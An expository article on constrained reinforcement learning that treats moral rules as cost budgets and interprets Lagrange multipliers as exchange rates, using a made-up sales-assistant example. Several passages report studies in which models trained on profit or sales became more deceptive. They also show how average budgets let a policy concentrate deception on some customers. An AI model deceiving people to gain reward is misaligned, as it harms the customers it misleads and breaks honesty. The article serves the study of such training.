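# Lagrange multipliers as exchange rates between moral constraints and reward

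## Moral rules as constraints on a system that maximises reward

A Lagrange multiplier is a number that sets how heavily breaches of a constraint count against the quantity being maximised in an optimisation problem. The method goes back to Joseph-Louis Lagrange in the eighteenth century, and economists have long used it to price scarce resources. Engineers use it to train artificial systems to earn as much reward as they can while keeping to a rule, such as one against deceiving people. During training, the multiplier rises when the system breaks the rule too often and falls when the system stays well within it. Under conditions that hold only some of the time, the multiplier's final value is an exchange rate, equal to the extra reward the system would earn if one more violation were permitted.

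### Reward, cost and a sales assistant

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step the system observes a situation (a *state*), takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each available action in every state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run of the task, often with later rewards scaled down. Both the policy and the world involve chance, so one policy can earn different returns on different runs. The goal of training is therefore the highest *expected* return, the average over all runs. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process.

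That description has no place for a moral rule. If deception earns more reward than honesty, training pushes towards deception. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found some experimental evidence of this. They had language models haggle over groceries such as rice and table salt, and trained a small one, Qwen3-8B, with its own bargaining profit as the only reward. After training as a seller, the model got better prices, but its honesty, which a second model rated on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by as much as 0.72. In one configuration, the average price ended up above the most the goods were worth to the buyer.

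A model can become less honest without selling much more. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. One Llama model won about 56% of its contests against its untrained version, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. A Qwen model's share rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but it sold almost nothing extra. Still, honesty often conflicts with sales. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a sales agent talked to a fixed buyer for three rounds, and different personality prompts moved the agent along a curve on which higher honesty scores went with lower sales scores.

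In this example, a company wants a sales assistant that does not deceive customers, and it can choose among three policies. The figures are per 100 conversations and are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Policy | Deceptions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 90 |
| C | 30 | 100 |

A company that looks only at reward picks C. To include the rule, the designer adds a second number, the *cost*, which counts or scores violations separately from the reward. Here the cost is 1 for each deception. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei defend this separation, arguing that "do"s belong in the reward and "don't"s in the cost. One of their reasons is that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. Robots that assemble different products need different rewards, but they can share the same cost for striking a human.

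They also consider the objection that designers can get the cost wrong just as they can get the reward wrong, in which case the constraint only moves the problem. They answer that any technique that learns rewards from human data can also learn costs. That seems right as far as it goes, but costs are still hard to specify for a rule like "do not deceive". Miceli-Barone and colleagues checked their honesty ratings with a second judge model. The two judges ranked the experiments almost identically but differed systematically in where they drew the line between a misleading statement and an outright lie. One judge might count ten deceptions where another counts fifteen, so any multiplier learned in training depends on the choice of judge.

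### The budget, and what it leaves open

With a cost in hand, the designer can state how much of it to allow. This amount is the *budget*, d. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected cost. The problem is then

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A Markov decision process with such a limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. If there are several rules, each has its own cost and budget. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for the moral conduct of systems that act over many steps, sets up the problem this way. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also describes ethical and social norms as restrictions on how an agent pursues its mission, but it writes them as logical formulas instead of budgets.

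If the sales company sets d at 10 deceptions per 100 conversations, policy C is ruled out, and B beats A. If it sets d at 0, only A remains. People must choose d, because the mathematics does not supply it. The method also treats every policy within that limit as equally acceptable under the rule. Ray and colleagues think this suits safety, because beyond some point reducing breaches further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. That is plausible for a robot that occasionally brushes past an obstacle, but less so for deception, because the tenth customer deceived has the same grounds for complaint as the thirtieth.

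The constraint limits an average over cases, so it does not forbid any individual violation. With a budget of 10, policy B satisfies the constraint even though it deceives ten people.

The average also doesn't show which ten conversations involve deception. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes limits on the violation rate over all situations, limits within each type of situation, and limits on each decision. It points out that a policy can meet the overall limit by never violating in easy scenarios and violating often in a hard one. If one conversation in ten is about refunds, an assistant that deceives every customer who asks for a refund, and nobody else, has the same violation rate as policy B.

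An average can hide how severe violations are as well as where they occur. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of an average cost budget of 25 per run. A policy can stay within that budget even if one run in ten has a cost of 100, because those runs add only 10 to the average.

A further problem arises when the cost is a score that can go below zero, as it can in language-model training with a budget for harm. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If the answer to one prompt scores −10 (very safe) and the answer to another scores 5 (unsafe), the average is −2.5, which meets a budget of zero despite the unsafe answer. They also started from a model whose average already met the budget while nearly half of its answers were unsafe.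 Further training under the average constraint did not improve safety. When they counted every negative score as zero, so that safe answers could no longer offset unsafe ones, the number of unsafe answers fell.

A plain count of deceptions does not have this defect, since it cannot fall below zero. Its average can be zero only if violations have probability zero, so an average constraint with a budget of exactly zero amounts to a ban. In practice the ban is less strict. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, engineers can only estimate an expected cost from a finite number of runs, and they cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one using a finite sample.

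*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers seven common formulations, including some stricter than a limit on expected cost, which require a constraint to hold with probability 1 over a whole run or at every step. These stricter formulations look like the better choice for tasks like collision avoidance, where *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single violation can be catastrophic. The expected-cost version remains popular largely because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so an engineer can subtract a multiple of the cost from the return and use an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

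### How training sets the multiplier

That subtraction is where the multiplier comes in. The *Lagrangian* of the problem is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d).

The bracket is the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the budget. The *multiplier* λ, which is never negative, converts that excess into units of reward. For policy C with a budget of 10, the excess is 20, so at λ = 1 the Lagrangian is 100 − 20 = 80. Policy A is 10 under budget, so its Lagrangian is 60 + 10 = 70. The added 10 is the term λd, which is the same for every policy and so cannot change their order. That order depends only on R(π) − λC(π), the policy's reward minus λ for every deception.

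Training chooses the policy to maximise L and λ to minimise it. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ can lower L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy stays within the budget, the smallest L equals the reward, because either λ or the bracket is zero. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the budget, as in the original problem.

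No one can try every λ against every policy, so training takes small steps. The system practises for a while with the current λ, the engineer's program measures the cost, and then it applies the *dual-ascent* rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d)).

The arrow means "replace the old value with the new one". The step size η (eta) is a small positive number that sets how fast λ changes. With η = 0.01 and a budget of 10, a stretch of training in which the assistant behaves like policy C raises λ by 0.2, while policy A lowers it by 0.1 and policy B leaves it unchanged. The max(0, …) stops λ from going negative, since a negative λ would reward the assistant for deceiving people.

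Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, update the policy and the multiplier at different speeds. The policy learns quickly from the reward minus λ times the cost at each step. The multiplier λ changes slowly, so the policy has time to adjust to one value before the next. They prove that this procedure settles on a policy within the budget, but only under certain assumptions, including that some small change can always improve a policy that breaks the rule. For the large neural networks used in practice, there is no general guarantee that even the average constraint will hold.

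### Fixed penalties and learned multipliers

Many engineers skip the update and choose the weight by hand. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments for robots, compares the two approaches using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and trips pay well enough, the car may earn more by driving in a way that causes collisions. With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

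Choosing the penalty by hand is hard because nobody can work out the right value from the rule. The designer knows that ten deceptions are tolerable and thirty are not, but the penalty that results in ten depends on what the assistant can gain by deceiving, which the designer learns only through training. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) repeat an earlier conclusion that finding the best multiplier can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

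Tessler and colleagues show that the same penalty can have very different effects on different tasks. They trained six simulated robots to keep average motor torque under 25%. This limit was meant to reduce wear, but the mechanism is the same for a moral rule. A fixed penalty of 0.1 kept a walking robot at 13.6% but left a swimming robot at 32.8%. Raising the penalty to 100 brought the swimmer down to 2.4%, but its reward fell to 11.7. With a learned multiplier, the swimmer used 24% and earned a reward of 72.7. The learned multiplier didn't hit the limit exactly, as three of the six robots finished slightly over it, the highest at 26.7%, and one finished at 15.2%.

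Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed penalties. They describe a fixed penalty as the dual-ascent rule with η set to zero, so that λ never changes from its starting value. On a small classification task with a target of 70% for one quantity, they tried the same twenty numbers as fixed penalties and as step sizes for a learned multiplier. None hit the target as penalties, but fifteen did as step sizes. The comparison slightly favours the multiplier, and they concede that a finer search might well find a penalty that works. But testing each penalty takes a full training run, and a step size only needs to be roughly right.

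Their other argument is more moral than computational. A budget is a public statement about conduct, which outsiders can check and dispute. If the company raises its budget from 10 deceptions to 15, everyone can see that it has relaxed the rule, but lowering a penalty from 2 to 1.5 may relax the rule just as much and look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues apply this argument only to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty may suit a preference better. A budget of ten deceptions doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the limit is firm but still permits some deception.

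A person chooses the budget, but training determines the multiplier. At the end of training, the multiplier λ on the rule against deception has a value in units of reward per deception. This value could easily be overinterpreted as what honesty costs the company or how much weight the assistant gives to honesty. It is unclear whether λ describes the assistant or the customers and products it happens to deal with. The assistant also learns under every value λ takes during training, so a multiplier that swings widely or climbs too far may train different conduct from one that settles. Even if the final value is an accurate exchange rate, it may have no moral meaning, because the sales a company forgoes by being honest may have nothing to do with why deceiving people is wrong.

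## When a multiplier is an exchange rate

To find how much reward one more permitted deception is worth, the sales company has to compare the rewards of the best assistants it could train with 10 and with 11 deceptions permitted per 100 conversations. Let V(d) be the highest expected return of any policy whose expected cost is at most the budget d. The slope of V at d is the *shadow price* of the rule, the reward gained per unit of budget for a very small increase. Under certain conditions, an optimal multiplier equals this slope.

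Each reward in the comparison comes from an assistant trained for its own budget. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a multiplier predicts how much the best attainable result changes after the engineer optimises again for the new limit, not how the existing policy would perform. An assistant trained for a budget of 10 keeps deceiving ten customers in a hundred until the company retrains it.

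### The best reward at each budget

The company's three policies earn 60 with no deceptions (A), 90 with 10 (B) and 100 with 30 (C). It can also mix them, by picking a policy at random at the start of each conversation. If A handles half the conversations and B the other half, the company gets 75 reward and 5 deceptions, and no other mixture does better on a budget of 5. Working through the other budgets in the same way gives

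V(d) = 60 + 3d for d from 0 to 10,

V(d) = 85 + 0.5d for d from 10 to 30,

V(d) = 100 for d above 30.

The graph of V is the *return–cost frontier*. Its slope is 3 at first, drops to 0.5 at a budget of 10, and is zero beyond 30, where the company already has the most profitable assistant available.

### From the multiplier to the slope

Training with a multiplier uses the Lagrangian, L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), instead of computing V. For a fixed λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L over all policies. D(λ) is at least V(d) because the policy that achieves V(d) stays within the budget. Its excess cost is therefore zero or negative, and subtracting λ times that excess from its reward leaves at least V(d).

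The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ), and a λ that solves it is an optimal multiplier, λ*. The difference between D(λ*) and V(d) is the *duality gap*. With a budget of 5, the highest Lagrangian at λ = 1 is 85, from policy B, and the highest at λ = 4 is 80, from policy A. D is lowest at λ = 3, where both policies give 75. V(5) is also 75, so the gap is zero.

When the gap is zero, every policy π satisfies

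R(π) − λ*(C(π) − d) ≤ V(d).

Now take some other budget d′ and any policy that stays within it. Its cost is at most d′, so its reward is at most V(d) + λ*(d′ − d). That includes the best such policy, and therefore

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d) for every budget d′.

On a graph, this is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the frontier at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. The inequality means that the gain per extra unit is at most λ* for a slightly larger budget, and the loss per unit is at least λ* for a slightly smaller one. If V has a single slope at d, that slope is λ*. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the inequality for constrained Markov decision processes in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, and Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel give the general version in *Convex Optimization*. Economists know the result as an instance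 of the *envelope theorem*.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small example with a smooth curve, minimizing x² while keeping x at 1 or more. The best x is 1, the lowest value of x² is 1, and the optimal multiplier is 2. If the limit on x is b instead of 1, the lowest value is b², and the slope of b² at b = 1 is also 2.

The inequality also holds for large changes of budget, but it gives only an upper bound on the reward. Starting from a budget of 5, where λ* = 3, it implies that the reward at a budget of 30 is at most 150, while the actual reward is 100. A low multiplier therefore guarantees that relaxing the rule will add little reward, and a high one guarantees that tightening it will lose a lot. A high multiplier doesn't guarantee a large gain from relaxing the rule by more than a little.

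All of this assumes that a finite λ* exists, that the gap is zero, and that training has actually found λ*.

### A policy strictly inside the budget

*Slater's condition* requires at least one policy that stays strictly below the budget. With a budget of 5, policy A meets the condition with 5 deceptions to spare. Ding and colleagues consider the condition mild, because designers usually know of some policy that stays well within the budget. That is plausible for deception too, although the judge model's errors could use up the slack. If the judge wrongly flags 2 conversations in every 100 however the assistant behaves, no policy can get below 2, so a budget of 2 fails the condition.

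The condition rules out an infinite multiplier. Suppose the rarest chances to deceive are also the most lucrative, so that V(d) = 60 + 10√d. The slope, 5/√d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, so no finite λ enforces a budget of zero. At a penalty of λ, the most profitable assistant still deceives 25/λ² customers per 100 conversations, which is 0.25 at λ = 10 and 0.0025 at λ = 100. Any positive budget, however small, makes the multiplier finite, because policy A then has some slack.

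A finite multiplier can exist even when Slater's condition fails. Boyd and colleagues note that linear constraints don't need to hold with strict inequality. The sales problem is linear in the shares of conversations that go to A, B and C, so it has optimal multipliers even at a budget of zero.

### Why the frontier is concave

V must also be *concave*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Each extra unit of budget is then worth no more than the one before. The sales frontier is concave because the company can mix its policies conversation by conversation. Concavity is less obvious for tasks with many steps. Ding and colleagues construct a constrained Markov decision process in which the return is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, and the set of parameters that satisfy the constraint is not convex (it does not contain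 every weighted average of its members).

For example, suppose a sale is worth 10 and requires an assistant to lie in two successive messages. An assistant that always lies earns 10, and one that never lies earns nothing. Averaging their behaviour message by message produces an assistant that lies with probability one half in each message. It tells one lie per conversation on average, which is halfway between the two. But it tells both lies in only a quarter of conversations, so it earns 2.5 on average, not the 5 that would be halfway between their earnings.

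Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, avoid the problem by describing a policy through how often it does each thing in each state. This description is the policy's *occupancy measure*:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down later rewards, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the values of ρ add up to 1. The expected return is the average reward over all states and actions, weighted by ρ and divided by (1 − γ), and the expected cost is calculated from the cost in the same way. Both are therefore linear in ρ, though not in the policy's action probabilities.

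The proof then needs the set of all occupancy measures to be convex, which Paternain and colleagues take from earlier work. Convexity means that the average of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some single policy. In the two-lie sale, this policy lies in the first message with probability one half, and lies in the second only if it lied in the first. At each state it imitates the two original assistants in proportion to how often each of them gets there. Only the liar reaches the second message having already lied, so the new policy copies the liar there. It earns 5, the average of what the two original assistants earn.

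Concavity follows quickly. Take the best policies for two budgets, d₁ and d₂, and average their occupancy measures with weights μ and 1 − μ. Because return and cost are linear, the resulting policy earns μV(d₁) + (1 − μ)V(d₂) and costs at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂. The best policy for that intermediate budget earns at least as much, so

V(μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂) ≥ μV(d₁) + (1 − μ)V(d₂).

Because V is concave, there is a straight line that touches its curve at d and lies on or above it everywhere. Slater's condition ensures that this line isn't vertical. If λ is the line's slope, no policy's Lagrangian can exceed V(d), so D(λ) equals V(d) and the duality gap is zero.

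Similar results hold in some related settings. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses one for tasks that never end, where the aim is a high long-run average reward, and *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) has one for agents that cannot observe the full state.

The result can fail when the designer wants a rule to hold in the worst case. For example, a company might want its limit on deception to hold for any plausible mix of customers. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states. The agent earns reward in one state and must spend a minimum amount of time in the other, and the designer knows the chance of moving between them only within a range.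 Ma and colleagues evaluate the reward at the chance that is worst for the reward, and the rule at the chance that is worst for the rule. Return and cost then no longer come from one occupancy measure, and the frontier is no longer concave.

Their calculated gap of 21/22 is a poor illustration because it assumes a minimum that no policy in their example can reach. But their formulas also give a gap at attainable minimums. If the minimum is 0.1, the best reward is about 1.727 and the dual problem gives about 1.755. The gap disappears when the chance of moving is known exactly. It also depends on which policies the designer allows, since Ma and colleagues cite a proof of zero gap for a different class of policies.

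### Networks of limited capacity

The convexity argument assumes that every policy is available, but a neural network can represent only some policies. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that the duality gap is not generally zero under this restriction. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) states that the gap is zero if Slater's condition holds and the occupancy measures the network can produce, together with their limits, form a convex set. A small network may not meet the convexity condition.

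Suppose the sales assistant's network can represent A, B and C but none of their mixtures. V then rises in steps, staying at 60 until the budget reaches 10, where it jumps to 90, and jumping again to 100 at 30. With a budget of 5, the lowest D is still 75, at λ = 3, but the best permitted reward is 60, so the gap is 15. The multiplier is still 3, but it no longer works as an exchange rate, because permitting a sixth deception would gain the company nothing and permitting the tenth would gain it 30.

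For networks with enough capacity, Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state, with a total error of at most ε. The value that the dual problem gives for the network then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + λB) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and the largest cost possible in a single step, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. If both maxima are 1, γ is 0.99, λ is 3 and ε is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 4, compared with a highest conceivable return of 100. The bound grows with λ, so it is loosest for the rules that cost the most to keep.

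Even when the shortfall in reward is small, λ* may be an inaccurate exchange rate. If reward rises with the budget in very small steps, its graph stays close to a smooth curve but has zero slope almost everywhere. λ* then predicts the effect of a budget change spanning many steps much better than the effect of allowing one more violation.

Paternain and colleagues also tested the effect of capacity in a simulated grid world. An agent had to cross by either a safe bridge or a shorter, unsafe one, and the constraint required it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They reduced the policy's capacity by making groups of squares share the same behaviour. The gap grew as the grouping became coarser, and with a very coarse grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

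They concede that most networks in use lack the flexibility their theorem assumes, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent an even split between two very different actions. A language model doesn't have this limit, because it assigns a separate probability to every possible next word or word fragment. But it may still be unable to represent some mixtures over a whole conversation, and training may not find the ones it can represent.

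### Reaching the optimum

Even when the theory holds, it applies to λ*, and an engineer only ever has the running multiplier. The two agree only if training has nearly solved the problem. In the grid world, Paternain and colleagues first computed the best policy for each λ exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm, and the gap effectively vanished. When they instead took one small learning step per update, which is closer to normal practice, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero.

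Ding and colleagues prove that one training method reaches the global optimum even though the problem is not concave, provided there are finitely many states and a separate parameter for each state and action. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, so halving the error takes four times as many updates. The guarantee covers the average over all the policies produced during training, so it does not ensure that the last policy is good. For networks that cannot represent every policy, a further error remains no matter how long training continues.

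Claims about trained systems often omit this condition. In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) train a question-answering system with separate budgets for edits to a graph of facts, steps taken, and text passed to a language model. They state the envelope result correctly for the optimal multipliers, then interpret their system's multipliers as the accuracy gained by relaxing each budget. But their convergence proof covers only a stationary point, where no small change to the policy helps. Lee warns that in non-convex problems the multipliers at such a point may not describe the global optimum. A multiplier learned this way seems better understood as an exchange rate among policies similar to the one that training found.

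### The price at each budget

If training can mix policies and does reach the optimum, the sales problem has the following solution.

| Budget d | Best policy | V(d) | Optimal λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 60 | 3 or more |
| Between 0 and 10 | Mix of A and B | 60 + 3d | 3 |
| 10 | B | 90 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Between 10 and 30 | Mix of B and C | 85 + 0.5d | 0.5 |
| 30 | C | 100 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Above 30 | C | 100 | 0 |

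We can check the last column by scoring each policy as its reward minus λ for every deception. A scores 60, B scores 90 − 10λ and C scores 100 − 30λ. A scores highest when λ is above 3, B when it is between 0.5 and 3, and C when it is below 0.5. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) observe in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that penalties and constraint levels trace out the same frontier but that the relation between them is not trivial. Here, every penalty between 0.5 and 3 leads to B, and A and B tie when the penalty is exactly 3. Such ties are one reason why, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, an optimal multiplier may not identify the optimal policy.

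At a budget of exactly 10, the frontier has a kink, and the rule has two exchange rates. Tightening the budget by one deception loses the company 3, while relaxing it by one gains 0.5. Any λ from 0.5 to 3 solves the dual problem, so the final λ depends on its starting value. Suppose the dual-ascent rule has a step size of 0.01 and the assistant adapts fully to each new λ. If λ starts at 0, the assistant behaves like policy C, and λ rises to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. The assistant then switches to policy B, which uses exactly the permitted 10 deceptions, and λ stops changing. If λ starts at 5, the assistant behaves like policy A, and λ falls by 0.1 per update until it reaches 3 or just below, where the assistant also settles on policy B. The two runs produce identical assistants, but their final multipliers differ by a factor of about five.

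With a budget of zero, every λ of 3 or more makes policy A the best choice, so an absolute ban on deception doesn't determine a unique λ. The lowest sufficient value equals what the company would gain per deception by permitting a few. Dual ascent may not find this value, because it lowers λ only when deceptions fall below the budget, and they can't fall below zero. If λ has climbed to 40 by the time the deceptions stop, it stays at 40, although the company is giving up only 3 per deception.

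### Unused budgets

With a budget of 40, the company trains policy C, which uses 30 and leaves 10 unused. A larger budget would change nothing, so the price is zero. The general rule is *complementary slackness*. If π* is an optimal policy and the duality gap is zero, then

λ*(C(π*) − d) = 0.

Either the policy π* uses the whole budget or the multiplier λ* is zero. The Lagrangian of π* at λ* can't exceed D(λ*), which equals the reward of π*. But if some budget were left over and λ* were positive, the Lagrangian would exceed that reward by a bonus for the unused part, which is a contradiction.

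The converse doesn't hold, because a fully used budget can also have a multiplier of zero. Policy C uses all of a budget of exactly 30, but zero is one of the optimal multipliers because a larger budget would not raise the reward. The constraint is *binding* only when relaxing the budget would raise the reward. The sales company's rule is binding at every budget below 30.

### An upper bound on the price

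The same reasoning gives a ceiling on λ*. Take any policy π̄ whose cost is strictly below the budget. Its Lagrangian at λ* is its reward plus λ* times its slack, and this can't exceed V(d). Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V(d) − R(π̄)) / (d − C(π̄)).

The multiplier is at most the reward given up by using a policy strictly inside the budget, divided by that policy's slack. With a budget of 5, policy A gives a bound of (75 − 60)/5 = 3, which equals the multiplier. With a budget of 20, V is 95 and policy A gives a looser bound of 35/20 = 1.75, while the multiplier is 0.5. Policy B is also strictly inside that budget, and its bound of 5/10 = 0.5 equals the multiplier.

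An engineer doesn't know V(d) before training, so they have to use a cruder figure, such as the highest reward the system could earn. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) derives a bound of this kind by dividing the maximum possible return by the slack of the most compliant policy. If the sales company uses 100 as its highest possible reward, policy A gives a bound of (100 − 60)/5 = 8 for a budget of 5, and 400 for a budget of 0.1. The true multiplier is 3 in both cases, so a very high bound on a strict rule mostly reflects how little slack there is.

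*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) proves that, with several rules, the bound applies to the sum of their multipliers. If one policy stays at least 5 below every budget and gives up 15 in reward, the multipliers sum to at most 15/5 = 3.

Engineers can use the bound to limit the multiplier in training, since the multiplier never needs to exceed it. Ding and colleagues cap λ at twice the crude bound. A cap based on an overestimate of the slack can be too low to enforce the rule. If the sales company had a budget of 5 and capped λ at 2, policy B would remain the most profitable choice at the cap, and the assistant would keep deceiving ten in every hundred customers.

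## Marginal price, total price and the units they come in

With a budget of 5 deceptions per 100 conversations, the sales company's optimal multiplier is 3. This multiplier is different from the total reward the company loses because of the rule and from the reward it loses per deception prevented, though any of the three could be taken for the rule's price.

### Four prices for one rule

The optimal multiplier λ* is a *marginal price*, the reward per extra deception for a slightly larger budget.

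The *total price* is the reward the company gives up by having the rule at all. Without the rule it would train policy C and earn 100. With a budget of 5 it earns 75, so the total price is 25. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, define a quantity of this kind, which they call the "price of morality":

ψ = max over all states s of |Uₘ(s) − Uₐ(s)|.

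Here Uₘ(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy that satisfies a moral principle, and Uₐ(s) is the expected return under the best policy that ignores it. Because ψ is a maximum, it measures the loss in the worst-affected state, however rarely that state occurs. The sales company loses 25 per 100 conversations, or an average of 0.25 per conversation. If the whole loss fell on the one conversation in ten that is about refunds, the company would lose 2.5 on each of those, and ψ would equal that loss.

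The *average price* is the total price divided by the number of violations prevented. Policy C deceives 30 customers and the constrained assistant deceives 5, so the constraint prevents 25 deceptions. The company gives up 25 in total, so the average price is 1 per deception prevented.

Finally, suppose the company drops the budget and trains the assistant on R − wC with a fixed weight w. The *enforcing weight* is the value w must exceed for every optimal policy to comply with the rule. For a budget of 5, it is 3, the weight at which policy A ties with the rule-breaking policy B.

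| Budget d | Marginal price λ* | Total price | Average price | Enforcing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or more | 40 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 25 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.5 to 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average price is never above the marginal price, because the frontier is concave and the company gives up its least profitable deceptions first. Cutting deceptions from 30 to 10 costs 0.5 per deception prevented, and cutting them from 10 to 5 costs 3 per deception, for a total of 25. Multiplying the marginal price of 3 by the 25 deceptions prevented gives 75, three times the true total.

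Total and marginal prices can also rank situations differently. Svegliato and colleagues simulated a self-driving car on three trips, where longer travel time meant lower reward. In one version, the car incurred penalties for neglecting duties of smooth and careful driving, and the expected penalty had to stay within a tolerance, which acts as a budget. They report the price as a percentage of what the unrestricted car achieves.

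| Tolerance | Price on trip 2 | Price on trip 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| 6 | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| 9 | 7.15% | 18.87% |

The duties cost more on trip 3 at every tolerance. But raising the tolerance from 3 to 6 recovers 4.72 percentage points on trip 2 and only 2.93 on trip 3. An engineer looking for the trip that the duties burden most would pick trip 3, and one looking for the trip where a little leniency helps most would pick trip 2. (The percentages have different baselines, so the order could change if the prices were in seconds.)

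### The weight that enforces a rule

In the sales example, the enforcing weight always equals the smallest optimal multiplier, as it does whenever the frontier is concave. This multiplier is the slope of the frontier just beyond the budget. If the weight is below that slope, the next deception adds more reward than the penalty removes. Raising the weight above the slope reverses this for the next deception and all later ones, since the later ones bring no more reward than the next.

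Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, call the search for such a weight *ethical embedding*. They score ethical conduct with penalties for breaking norms and bonuses for praiseworthy acts, and they count a policy as ethical only if it achieves the best possible expected score on both. The task is to find a weight w such that every policy that maximises

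individual reward + w × (penalties + bonuses)

is ethical and earns as much individual reward as any ethical policy can.

They prove that a suitable weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. For any given unethical policy, a large enough weight makes it score worse than an ethical one. Finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state), so the largest of these weights rules out every unethical policy. The proof depends on that finiteness. In the earlier example where V(d) = 60 + 10√d, no finite weight enforces a ban.

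Their worked example is a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw it at another agent, get past without hitting anyone, or push it into a bin.

| Policy | Individual reward | Ethical score | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

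The last two policies tie at a weight of exactly 0.7, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight at 0.71. Using the bin has a total price of 4.08 in reward and raises the ethical score by 12.4, an average of 0.33 per point. The enforcing weight is about twice the average because the final improvement gives up the most reward per point, at 1.68 for 2.4 points.

Larger environments don't allow an exact calculation. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest sufficient weight by trial. In their game, five agents gather apples to survive, and the ethical course is for those with a surplus to donate to the others. They first trained agents to put the ethical score strictly ahead of individual reward, as a reference. They then trained new agents at different weights, halving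 the range each time, to find the lowest weight at which the ethical score came close to the reference. That weight was 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient gatherers and about 1.72 when four were. Weights of 5 or more reduced individual reward for little ethical gain. These figures are less exact than the 0.7 in the garbage game because they depend on the learning algorithm and on how close to the reference the score must be.

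Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a fixed weight, to train language models, but they penalise only the excess over the budget:

R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − d).

With an ordinary penalty above 3, the sales company gets policy A, although the budget allows 5 deceptions. The enforcing weight is still 3 if the first 5 deceptions are free, but any λ above 3 then leads to the mix of A and B that uses the whole budget and earns 15 more.

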